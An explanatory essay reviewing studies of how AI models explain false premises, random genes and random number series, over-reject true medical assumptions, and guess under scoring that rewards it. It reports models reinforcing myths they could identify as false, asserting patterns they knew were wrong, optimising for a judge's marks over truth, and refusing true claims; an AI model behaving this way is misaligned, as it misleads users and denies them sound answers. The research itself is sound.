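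Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested AI models on about 13,000 plausible claims about health, science and general knowledge, most of which fact-checkers or other people had already labelled true or false. For each claim, they used five requests that assumed its truth more and more strongly, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. Another AI model then recorded whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral.

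With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, disagreeing with 73.7% of them, but it clearly pushed back on only 20% of the questions in BullshitBench. The two tests differ in wording and scoring, and some requests in the first were neutral, but a gap that large suggests that they measure different abilities. Someone who judged Gemini 2.5 Pro only by its response to nonsense would have underrated its answers about health and science.

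Sathyanathan and colleagues also tested true claims, so we don't have to assume how often models agree with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 86.2% of the true claims and at most 26.3% of the false ones, so it was at least 3.3 times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model from OpenAI, agreed with 75.1% and at most 41.9%, a ratio of at least 1.8. At these minimum ratios, a claim with a 20% chance of being true would rise to about 45% if Gemini agreed with it, or 31% if GPT-OSS did. Either gain is useful, but the claim would still be more likely false than true.

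The ratios fall when users press harder. When users demanded an article with evidence, the reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims. Even if the models had never challenged a true claim, the ratio for an unchallenged claim would have been at most 2.7 for the best model and 1.4 for the worst. A student who asks a model for a persuasive essay about a health claim should therefore learn less from the essay than from the answer to a neutral question.

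Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. In 43% of them, the models selected favourable information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. The models invented evidence in only about 12%, almost always when the user had asked for an article. Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than inventions, as in the coffee example.

### Knowing a claim is false and saying so

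A model can answer a question as if its premise were true, even when it can identify that premise as false. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, built a test called EchoMist, whose questions are based on widespread, potentially harmful misinformation. They found some of the questions in real chatbot conversations and on social media, and had GPT-4 write others in the same style. The question in the paper's title assumes that 5G phone masts give off dangerous radiation. Another, about how schools should manage children's energy on high-sugar days such as Halloween, wrongly assumes that sugar makes children hyperactive.

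Guo and colleagues tested 15 models and scored each response from 1 (accepted or reinforced the false claim) to 5 (identified and fully corrected it). OpenAI's o1 did best but still reinforced the misinformation in 25.8% of its responses. GPT-4 did so in 37.3%, and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B in 57%. Every model did much better when the user asked directly whether the claim was true.

Guo and colleagues then gave the models multiple-choice questions about the false claims and their true counterparts. Llama 3.1 70B answered 81.8% correctly, so ignorance explains only part of its 57%. Among five ways of expressing the same false claim, the models did worst on questions that assumed the claim was true without stating it, and about 60% of their responses passed on the misinformation. "Why does coffee raise blood pressure?" is slightly more explicit, since it names the effect.

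Models did worst on claims that first appeared in 2025, mostly after their training had ended. Most of them gave the lowest-scoring kind of response more than 70% of the time. They seldom suggested checking the claim, though that would have been a sensible reply to a claim absent from their training. A model with access to a search engine might do better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about what models say on new treatments and recent events, which are also the subjects readers know least about.

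Training can help, and it can carry over to new subjects. Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose training included questions with false premises, corrected hidden misinformation over 12% more often than the original, even though the training questions came from different fields. So training a model to reject nonsense might also improve its response to plausible falsehoods, though probably by less.

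### A test with both halves of the ratio

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small on-device language model that Apple lets other companies use in their apps. They gave it 110 unanswerable questions with false premises, many about things that do not exist, and 150 ordinary questions that it could answer. The model confidently answered 69.1% of the unanswerable questions and refused 0.7% of the ordinary ones.

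An answer from this model therefore has a likelihood ratio of 99.3 ÷ 69.1, or about 1.4, so it would raise a 20% chance that the premise is true only to 26%. A refusal is far more informative, because the model refused questions with false premises about 44 times as often as ordinary ones. However, that figure depends on a single refusal among the 150 ordinary questions and could easily be much lower.

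Pandey and colleagues also looked for signs that might warn a user of a wrong answer. They compared 858 correct answers with 2,161 wrong ones, all of which the model had given with high confidence, on 15 visible features such as length, hedging and specificity. A program trained on these features separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These were short factual answers, though, and a long explanation gives a knowledgeable reader more to examine.

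Three other models of about the same size accepted between 7.3% and 26.4% of the false premises, so size alone does not explain the failure. One of them, a small version of Llama, accepted 12.7%, while a much larger Llama model accepted 57% on EchoMist. Models apparently reject questions about things that do not exist more easily than they reject popular myths, so how often a model rejects one kind of falsehood is a poor predictor of how often it will reject another.

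### Repeating a falsehood or inventing one

A model that explains something false may have invented the explanation, or it may be repeating what somebody wrote. In one clear case of repetition, chatbots described a disease as real after Swedish researchers made it up and planted accounts of it online. A person who looked up the disease could have found the same accounts and made the same mistake.

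When a model repeats its sources, its explanation is about as reliable as they are, and a reader can check it by asking who first described the disease and whether anyone independent has seen a patient. If the model invents the explanation, there is no source to find, so a search that turns up nothing should lower the reader's confidence. A model can also do both at once. If a chatbot had gone beyond the planted accounts and described how the made-up disease damages cells, it would have been repeating the name and inventing the mechanism.

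The tests fall at different points between these extremes. People had written a lot about the dangers of 5G before Guo and colleagues collected the EchoMist questions, so a model that accepted the premise may have been drawing on that writing. The misapplied mechanisms in BullshitBench were new to the models, so an answer that accepted one had to combine real facts in a way that probably no source had. BullshitBench is therefore the better test of whether models make up explanations, while EchoMist is closer to what happens when a worried parent asks about something they saw online.

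### When a model objects too much

Telling a model to be suspicious would make it reject more false premises, but it would also reject true ones. Wang and colleagues used four collections of questions, including (QA)² and CREPE, to test a range of methods for catching false premises. Methods that did better on false premises almost always did worse on true ones. Models that simply answered the question did best on true premises but rarely rejected false ones. Requiring a model to decide first whether the question contained a false premise made it reject more false premises but do worse on true ones.

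One of the collections, Cancer-Myth, consists of questions about cancer that an AI model wrote and experts checked. Wang and colleagues extracted the assumptions from these questions and had models judge each one separately. Gemini 3 Flash, with access to web search, rejected 96 of the 100 false assumptions but accepted only 36 of the 116 true ones. An open model trained for clinical use did no better. On simple facts about people and places, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false assumptions and accepted 76% of the true ones, so it failed to accept true assumptions much more often in medicine.

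Over-correction makes a model's acceptance of an assumption better evidence than its objection, which is the reverse of the usual case. A model like this accepts 31% of true medical assumptions and 4% of false ones, so it is about 8 times as likely to accept a true assumption as a false one. Its objections are weak evidence that an assumption is false, because it objects to 69% of true assumptions and 96% of false ones. In a thousand assumptions of which 13% were false, it would reject about 125 false ones and 600 true ones, so more than four out of five objections would be mistaken. Patients probably hold more false beliefs about cancer than the average chatbot user holds about everyday matters, but even if half the assumptions were false, about 42% of the objections would be mistaken.

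Wang and colleagues combined the scores for true and false premises, using their estimate that 13% of ordinary questions have a false one. Simply answering the question did best on this combined score. The calculation gives equal weight to questioning a true premise and accepting a false one, which may suit general knowledge better than medicine. If a model questions a sound treatment that a doctor recommended, the patient loses some time and perhaps some trust, but a patient who believes that a special diet can replace chemotherapy may lose much more if the model explains how the diet works.

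The trade-off may not be fixed. Guo and colleagues tried two remedies on EchoMist: having the model check each question for misinformation before answering, and giving it search results. Both improved responses to false premises, by 13.4% and 15.7% for GPT-4, and they judged that performance on true premises remained reasonable. But their true premises were counterparts of well-known myths, and were probably easier to confirm than an assumption about a particular cancer treatment. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the over-correction to the models' tendency to reject premises they could not verify. Telling a user that a premise is unconfirmed would often be more accurate than accepting or rejecting it.

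## Do models find mechanisms in random data?

Researchers can also give a model material with nothing to explain, such as genes picked at random, and count how often it offers an explanation anyway. This is a negative control, a test on a case where researchers know the effect is absent. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus may run the same test on clean water. If the water tests positive, a positive result from a patient means little. Because researchers know that chance produced the material, they can measure the denominator of the likelihood ratio directly, without first settling whether a disputed claim is true.

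### Random groups of genes

Biologists often finish an experiment with a list of genes, such as those that become more active when a virus infects a cell, and have to work out what the genes do together. The usual method is enrichment analysis, a statistical test of whether the list overlaps with a known group of genes more than chance would predict. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2023) tested five language models on this task. Each model had to name the genes' shared function, write a short essay supporting its answer, and state its confidence from 0 to 1. A model with no confidence had to answer "System of unrelated proteins" instead of naming a function.

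The researchers took 100 groups from the Gene Ontology, a database in which experts group genes by function, and made half-random and fully random versions of them. GPT-4 had high or medium confidence in its names for 98% of the real groups, and it declined to name 87% of the fully random ones. It was therefore about 7.5 times as likely to name a real group as a random one (98 ÷ 13), a likelihood ratio that would raise a 20% chance that the genes share a function to 65%. Enrichment analysis did about as well. It found the right function for every real group, as expected, because it searches the same database. It found nothing significant in 85% of the random groups, so its ratio was about 6.7.

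Gemini-Pro and Mixtral-Instruct named the real groups about as accurately as GPT-4 but were also confident about random ones. Someone who compared the three only on real groups would have had little reason to prefer one.

Enrichment analysis usually still reported a function for the half-random groups, and it was not wrong to do so, because half the genes in those groups did share one. GPT-4 reported lower confidence on these groups, and Hu and colleagues count this difference in GPT-4's favour, as a sign of caution.

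The random-group control is most useful when nobody knows the right answer. Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 300 groups of genes from real experiments. For 260 of them, enrichment analysis found no known function whose genes overlapped with the group by even 10%, yet GPT-4 confidently named 97 of these. If each of the 260 groups resembled either the real groups or the random ones in the earlier test, about 24 of the 97 names would be false alarms. This rough estimate would be impossible without the results from the random groups.

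Four scientists checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's essays on 20 of the experimental groups and verified 88% of them. This is good evidence that the essays' facts were mostly accurate, but weaker evidence that the genes work together, because many of the sentences describe a single gene and would be just as true in an essay about a random group.

All five models are now out of date. *PathGround* (Ye, 2026) tested a later model, GPT-4.1, which newer models have also replaced. Ye built 229 groups of genes from two databases of biological pathways, which are sets of genes that work together on a task such as breaking down sugar. For each group, GPT-4.1 had to name three to five pathways and give a one-sentence reason for each. Every group contained genes from at least one real pathway, so the test was only a partial negative control. It measured how often the model added pathways that the genes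 did not support.

Almost all the pathways GPT-4.1 named (96.7%) exist, but the genes supported only 70.8% of its answers, compared with 97.9% for enrichment analysis. In one group, Ye mixed genes from two pathways, and GPT-4.1 added a third pathway that contained none of the genes. The 70.8% may be slightly too low, because the two databases divide up the same biology differently and a reasonable answer could match the wrong entry. The wording of the reasons was not a useful sign of which answers were unsupported, because GPT-4.1 worded 93.8% of its unsupported answers and 91.2% of its supported ones cautiously.

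For 60 of the groups, Ye also gave GPT-4.1 the same genes in a different order. The order has no biological meaning, but the model returned the same set of pathways only 27% of the time. It usually kept the main pathway but replaced a secondary one and gave a new reason for including the replacement.

### Random numbers, and permission to say so

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) ran a control that requires no biology. The title is Francis Bacon's term for a group of human errors that includes seeing more order in the world than there is. They showed five models the first five numbers of 724 series and asked for the regularity in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, and every model described all of these correctly. Another 100 series were random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. On average, the models called only 12.8% of these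 random and nearly always stated a rule for the rest. Some rules from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini referred to atomic numbers, football players, tarot cards or telephone country codes, and did not fit the numbers.

Asking a model to explain "the regularity" assumes that there is one, so this control also contains a false premise. Ishikawa and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an added sentence telling the models they could call a series random if they found no significant regularity. The average rose to 75.8%. The table gives the results for the 100 random series and the likelihood ratio of a stated rule, assuming that a model always states a rule when one exists.

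| Model | Called random, original request | Called random, with permission | Likelihood ratio, original request | Likelihood ratio, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% | 1.2 | 14 |
| o3 | 28% | 87% | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For four of the five models, adding one sentence that allowed them to find no rule made their explanations fairly good evidence, when before they had been nearly worthless. On series that did follow a rule, the models did about as well as before or slightly better. This is more encouraging than the tests on false premises, in which models that became more likely to reject false premises also rejected more true ones. But the rules here were easy to find. When Ishikawa and colleagues changed one number by 1 in each series with a slightly harder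 rule, o4-mini called 59% of the altered series random, though many people would say that they followed a rule with one mistake. On harder material, allowing a model to find no pattern might lead it to miss real ones.

The gene study also allowed its models to decline to give a name, so GPT-4's 87% may be close to the best it could do. It might have given a name more often if a biologist had pasted in a list of genes and asked only what they do together.

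Ishikawa and colleagues used o3 to judge whether each stated rule was correct, including the rules o3 had written. With the original request, o3 stated rules for 72 of the 100 random series, but as a judge it accepted only 24 of those rules. They conclude that o3 asserted patterns it could recognise as wrong. This is probably true of many of the 48 rejected rules, since checking a rule against five numbers is easy. But the judging prompt also included a description of how the series had been generated, which o3 did not have when it wrote the rules. Some of the 24 accepted rules may also mean little, because a complicated enough formula can fit any five numbers. All five models tested have since been superseded.

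### How rarely models propose that nothing will happen

In both of these tests, the right answer was that there was no pattern. In ordinary research nobody knows the answer in advance, and a scientist has to decide whether "no effect" is worth proposing. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models propose it. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used an AI model to extract the puzzle behind each paper, the background facts and the hypotheses. They then gave 26 models only the puzzle and the background, and asked each for as many hypotheses as the paper contained.

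A hypothesis counted as null only if it predicted that an effect would be absent, for example that speaking two languages does not improve mental control once family income and education are taken into account. The formal "no difference" statement that accompanies most statistical tests did not count.

Authors proposed a null in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the rate was 1.03% for authors, while the highest rate among the 18 models tested was 0.33%, for a small version of Llama. GPT-4.1 proposed a null for 0.06% of the papers and o3 for 0.02%. Giving the models the papers' introductions made little difference, and a model that could search the web did no better.

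In 90.6% of the cases where authors did propose a null, none of the models did. One group of authors, for example, predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their feelings about the opposing party, because those feelings rest on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would make people warmer towards the other side. OpenAI's o3 predicted that it would soften weak partisans and harden strong ones, who would react against it. Both models gave a mechanism, and o3's could explain a change in either direction.

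Even the model with the highest rate of agreement with the authors proposed a null for fewer than 2% of the papers in which the authors had proposed one. The other models predicted only effects at least 98% of the time, whether or not the authors expected one. A model's prediction of an effect was therefore almost no evidence about whether the authors expected one.

This is weaker evidence of error than the random genes provide, because the authors' null hypotheses may have been wrong. The authors also had the advantage of writing their papers after seeing their results, and some may have adjusted their hypotheses to fit. Some of the puzzles included a question that assumed an effect, such as how an ingredient affects the quality of a solar cell's film. And since authors rarely propose null hypotheses themselves, the difference is between two low rates.

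The measurement seems sound. The program that identified nulls flagged only one answer in 10,000 from some models, so its false alarm rate must be far below its 0.5% error rate on test cases, which would seem too high for something found in 1% of papers. When Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison on 10,000 journal articles published in 2026, too recent for the models to have seen, authors proposed nulls in 1.01% and no model exceeded 0.35%.

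They also searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science for null statements, which say that an effect or difference was absent. The share of papers without any null statements had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI may have contributed by steering researchers towards positive hypotheses, but the timing alone cannot establish that. Polishing by AI is probably not the cause, because the share of null statements did not change in a test where a model polished 100,000 older abstracts.

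The models that proposed hypotheses date from 2025 or earlier and have been superseded, and it is hard to guess how their successors would do. Models trained to reason at length recognised random numbers more often than the others under the original request, but they were among the least likely to propose a null hypothesis.

### AI judges that accept nearly every idea

Bao and colleagues also sent scientists five AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, the probability that it was true, and their willingness to pursue it. 5,259 scientists provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They were most willing to pursue hypotheses that they thought probable and resembled their own work. Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue the hypotheses, even though both groups rated the quality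 about the same. All the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings.

Three AI models then rated the hypotheses on the same scale. They mostly gave scores a little above the middle, treating nearly every idea as acceptable, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the models to use extreme scores where appropriate increased the spread of their ratings by only a third of a point. The correlation between the AI ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, so the AI ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists'. Two of the models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash).

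A judge that approves nearly everything has the same problem as a model that explains everything. The AI judges did better when asked which of two hypotheses was more likely to be true, agreeing with the scientist 60% or 61% of the time. That is close to the 61% rate at which independent reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better. However, the AI judges' choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

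Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on the scientists' ratings, and its versions for biology and social science agreed with scientists on 62% to 69% of pairs. So AI judges can improve on the poor results. But the scientists could be wrong too, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were correct.

*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) contains 3,008 questions with known answers, taken from school materials. Each question pairs an assertion with a possible reason for it. In some pairs, both statements are true but the second does not explain the first. For example, one part of the brain coordinates movement and another controls coughing, but neither fact explains the other. These pairs work as a negative control for judges because there is no explanation to accept.

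They report that larger models accept explanations too readily. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), correctly rejected 87% of the true but irrelevant reasons, while the 70-billion version rejected only 64%. But the small model also rejected 88% of the genuine explanations, so its approval was worthless as evidence. The large model made more errors on the irrelevant reasons but separated the two better, accepting 85% of genuine explanations and 36% of irrelevant reasons, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

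The pattern does not hold for every model family either. Microsoft's larger Phi-4 model rejected 78% of the irrelevant reasons and the smaller one 65%, and the larger model's approval had a ratio of about 3.5. Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters both rejected only 36%. Liu and colleagues think that models mistake similar subject matter for a causal link. The pairs that Phi-4 wrongly accepted were more similar in meaning than those it correctly rejected, but the difference was small. All 21 models were open and from older generations, so these figures don't describe the strongest judges now in use.

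### Testing an AI scientist against chance

Some AI systems now search the literature, analyse data and write up their own discoveries. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses about radiation and cancer from one such system, KOSMOS. For each, they checked how often random genes would have done as well as those KOSMOS chose.

KOSMOS proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps protect against cancer. The idea makes biological sense, since cells use some of the same machinery to detect damage and to activate p53. But in data from four cell types, the correlation was weak and negative (−0.40), and 75.6% of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative.

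Nusrat and Nusrat call this hypothesis refuted, which goes too far. Four cell types can be ranked in 24 ways, and 18 of those rankings give a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.4. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance one time in twelve. The data could hardly have supported the hypothesis or ruled it out. The audit therefore shows that KOSMOS had almost no evidence for its claim, but the claim could still be true.

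The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, could predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT was matched or beaten by 34% of random genes. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell types, and only 0.39% of random genes matched it. The third hypothesis was that 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. They ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets, but 37% of random sets were linked to at least as large a difference in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat judged this result ambiguous.

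They count CDO1 as a real discovery, and it is the most promising of the three. But 0.39% of 10,000 random genes is 39 genes, and the audit used the same data that KOSMOS analysed. If KOSMOS found CDO1 by searching those data for strong correlations, it would probably have found a gene that stood out whether or not that gene matters. Measuring CDO1 in a new set of cells would test whether the correlation was due to chance.

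## Why do models produce a story for whatever they are given?

A language model that explains a false effect is usually doing what its training rewarded. The habit begins with the text models learn from, and later training can strengthen or weaken it. Researchers have measured some of the causes and so far only conjectured others.

### Learning from text that answers its own questions

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In these documents, a reason usually follows a "why" question. A textbook might ask why caffeine keeps people awake, but few ask why it turns hair green and then point out that it does not. A model trained on such text will usually follow a "why" question with a reason too.

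Scientific papers probably add to this, because their authors mostly expect and report effects. Bao and colleagues found that authors predicted no effect in only about 1% of the sampled papers. Both points are conjecture. Testing them would require training otherwise identical models on collections with different shares of null results and rejected premises.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a narrower point, which is that pretraining leads models to produce falsehoods even if every document in the collection is true. Their proof starts from the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. Half of the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting. It counts a statement as true if it would write that statement with a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided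 by the number of possible errors. The proof then links mistakes in sorting to mistakes in writing:

share of writing that is false ≥ 2 × share missorted − (number of true statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's writing and the share of the training text that lie above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. The middle term is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If both terms are close to zero, a model that missorts 15% of statements will write falsehoods at least about 30% of the time.

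The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the sorting task. If the model wrongly accepts a tenth of all possible errors, its sorting mistakes rise by 5 percentage points. But the model gives each of those errors more than an equal share of probability, so they make up more than 10% of its writing. Rejecting true statements has a similar effect, since nearly everything else below the threshold is false.

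Models have the most trouble telling true from false when facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Physiology has much more pattern than birthdays, so this figure doesn't apply to coffee and blood pressure. But the training text may describe adenosine receptors thousands of times and a particular long-term study only once. A model could easily learn to describe the receptors accurately and still be wrong about coffee's effect on blood pressure.

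The theorem does not imply that every model must guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, although it is useless at predicting text. Whether a finished model guesses therefore depends partly on what developers reward after pretraining.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more than 50% likely to be right.

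Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. They argue that developers who train models to do well on tests that penalise doubt are also teaching them to guess, and that adding a few separate tests for falsehoods will not solve this while the main tests stay the same. Their reasoning about incentives is convincing, but it does not measure the effect. Measuring it would require training the same model twice, once with scoring that penalises doubt and once with scoring that does not.

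Some tests already penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including health and law. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. The researchers' employer, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also publishes a "hallucination rate". Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. In effect, the rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the correct answer.

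Among leading models in autumn 2026, this rate ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, two newer OpenAI models. A model with a high rate can still answer many questions correctly, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, with more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

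The table uses the October figures to work out what happened to all the questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 would beat Gemini 4 Carbon by about 7 points on a test that counted only right answers, but it loses by 6 when wrong answers are subtracted. This supports the claim that ordinary scoring makes guessing look good, though it does not show that ordinary scoring caused any of these models to guess. The last column matters most to someone reading a single answer, and the model that gives the most right answers has the worst result there.

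These questions ask for facts, so the rates may not carry over to explanations. A model that declines to guess a date might still explain an effect that does not exist. On BullshitBench, Claude models rejected nonsense far more often than Gemini models did. That roughly reverses the order here, although the two tests covered different generations of models.

### Rewarding what convinces

After pretraining, developers also train models to give answers that people rate highly. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that this training made their models no better at answering questions about long passages or at programming. But people who had a few minutes to check the answers accepted wrong ones more often, by about 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems. Those models are now several generations old.

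More recently, AI judges have taken over much of this rating. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) measured how optimising hypotheses for such a judge affected their truth. They changed the instructions around the models but did not retrain the models. They pre-registered the study, fixing the criteria for success before running each test.

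Yang and Shi checked every hypothesis against two existing tables of machine-learning results, for which researchers had already run all the possible experiments. One table covers small image-recognition networks and the other covers 30,000 combinations of training settings. A typical hypothesis is that a change to one part of a network helps less when another part is missing. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses about the networks, 198 are true, so a random pick would be true 11% of the time. When they simply asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for ten hypotheses, about 79% were true.

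They then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the instructions over three rounds to get higher scores from an AI judge that rated novelty and quality. The scores rose on both tables for all three models that wrote hypotheses (Sonnet, Opus and GPT-6 Astra), but the share of true hypotheses fell by 46% to 68%.

The new instructions banned two kinds of hypothesis "because experts find them obvious", and those were the kinds most often true. But the ban cannot explain the fall in the share of true hypotheses on the table of training settings. There, 35% to 43% of the hypotheses written under the new instructions were true, compared with 80% to 96% of the models' ordinary hypotheses of the same permitted kind.

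Each hypothesis came with a sentence on why it should hold, so the judge might have been responding to better stories. Yang and Shi removed these sentences and had it mark the hypotheses again. It still gave the new ones higher marks in four of six comparisons, always for novelty, so the stories explain at most part of the preference. In earlier tests, the judge gave higher quality marks to sets with more true hypotheses, but higher novelty marks to sets that other models rated unlikely. A judge that marked only quality might have done less harm. The result comes from one set of instructions, produced in one run of the optimiser.

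In another run, the optimiser aimed for true hypotheses that other models doubted, using the tables to check which ones were true. It produced a method in which Sonnet drafts 30 hypotheses and then, in a separate step, keeps the ten that best meet two conditions. Sonnet should think them at least 55% likely to be true, and it should expect other models to put them below 50%. Yang and Shi noticed this method while rescoring 19 candidates, then tested it in new runs on the image-recognition networks. With it, 83% of Sonnet's hypotheses were true, compared with 79% and 74% in two batches that Sonnet wrote directly.

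The method did more to increase the number of true hypotheses that other models had not expected. Yang and Shi had other models estimate the probability of every possible hypothesis, and corrected these estimates for systematic error. A set's score rises by 0.7 for a true hypothesis with an estimate of 30%, and falls by 0.3 for a false one. Sets chosen by the two-step method scored 2.87 on average, compared with 1.10 for sets written directly and 1.32 for ten hypotheses picked at random from the same drafts. Keeping the ten that Sonnet considered most likely to be true gave no gain.

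Much of the improvement came from about ten recurring hypotheses, and Yang and Shi confirmed it only for Sonnet on one of the tables. Even so, an optimiser that could check the truth raised it a little, while one that had only a judge's marks to work from raised the marks and lost about half or more of the truth.

### Practising on problems that have answers

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Nearly all of these problems make sense, so a model would rarely earn a reward for objecting to one. It may therefore learn to solve whatever it receives without checking whether the problem makes sense.

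Researchers have measured the result better than the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on AbstentionBench (2025), their collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, and found that reasoning training made models 24% worse at declining on average. Longer reasoning did not reliably help on BullshitBench either. But the effect is not uniform, since the reasoning models that Ishikawa and colleagues tested recognised random numbers more often than most of the others. The obvious experiment would be to add impossible problems to the training, reward the model for objecting to them, and test whether it also objects to false premises elsewhere.

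### From premise to explanation

A model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on all the text so far. If an answer begins "Coffee raises blood pressure by", almost any sensible continuation is a mechanism. Saying that coffee has no such effect would contradict the opening, and such contradictions are rare in the text that models learn from.

Zhang and colleagues measured something similar in 2023 with questions such as whether a number is prime. GPT-4 usually began its answer with yes or no. When that first word was wrong, it often supported the mistake with further false statements, such as an incorrect multiplication. When asked about these statements separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false, so it could have avoided most of them if it had not already given an answer. It is reasonable to infer that accepting a false premise has the same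 effect, but these questions did not contain false premises. A model that reasons before it answers also has a chance to reconsider, which GPT-4 did not have.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described an earlier stage of this process in how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. They found a group of features (patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable ideas) that leads it to say it cannot answer. These features are active by default. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers.

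The researchers also asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. It replied that it did not know. When they artificially activated the features for familiar names, it answered that he plays chess. They suggest that ordinary falsehoods can arise in the same way, when a model recognises a name but has little other information about the person.

If something similar happens with causes, it would help explain why models reject nonexistent things more easily than popular myths. Coffee and blood pressure are both very familiar, so a question about them would switch off the model's default of declining to answer, whether or not it had learned anything about how they are connected. This is speculation. The experiments covered one model, now old, and concerned facts about people.

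### Information that does not reach the answer

A model can also contain information that its answer does not express. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight open models on 80 yes-or-no questions about causes. Each question described an imaginary world that contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and the right answer followed from the description. The models answered correctly between 35% and 52.5% of the time, roughly the rate expected from random guessing.

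Ding and Zhang then trained a probe, a simple statistical program that predicts the answer from a model's internal activity. They trained it only on questions that agreed with common sense. On the questions about imaginary worlds, it predicted the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model. A probe trained on shuffled answers did much worse, so the first probe's accuracy was not just due to the large amount of activity it could search.

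The probe's success shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, Ding and Zhang erased the relevant pattern from one model's activity. Swapping cause and effect in a question normally changes the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers, and the erasure shrank this change by 96%. But pushing the activity along the same pattern did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. The pattern seems to affect the probabilities without fully determining which answer the model gives.

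The models in this experiment mostly erred by sticking to common sense, which is what a person asking about real cigarettes would want. The experiment does not show a model recognising a false premise and explaining it anyway. Guo and colleagues came closer with Llama 3.1 70B, which often reinforced myths even though it could usually identify them as false.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

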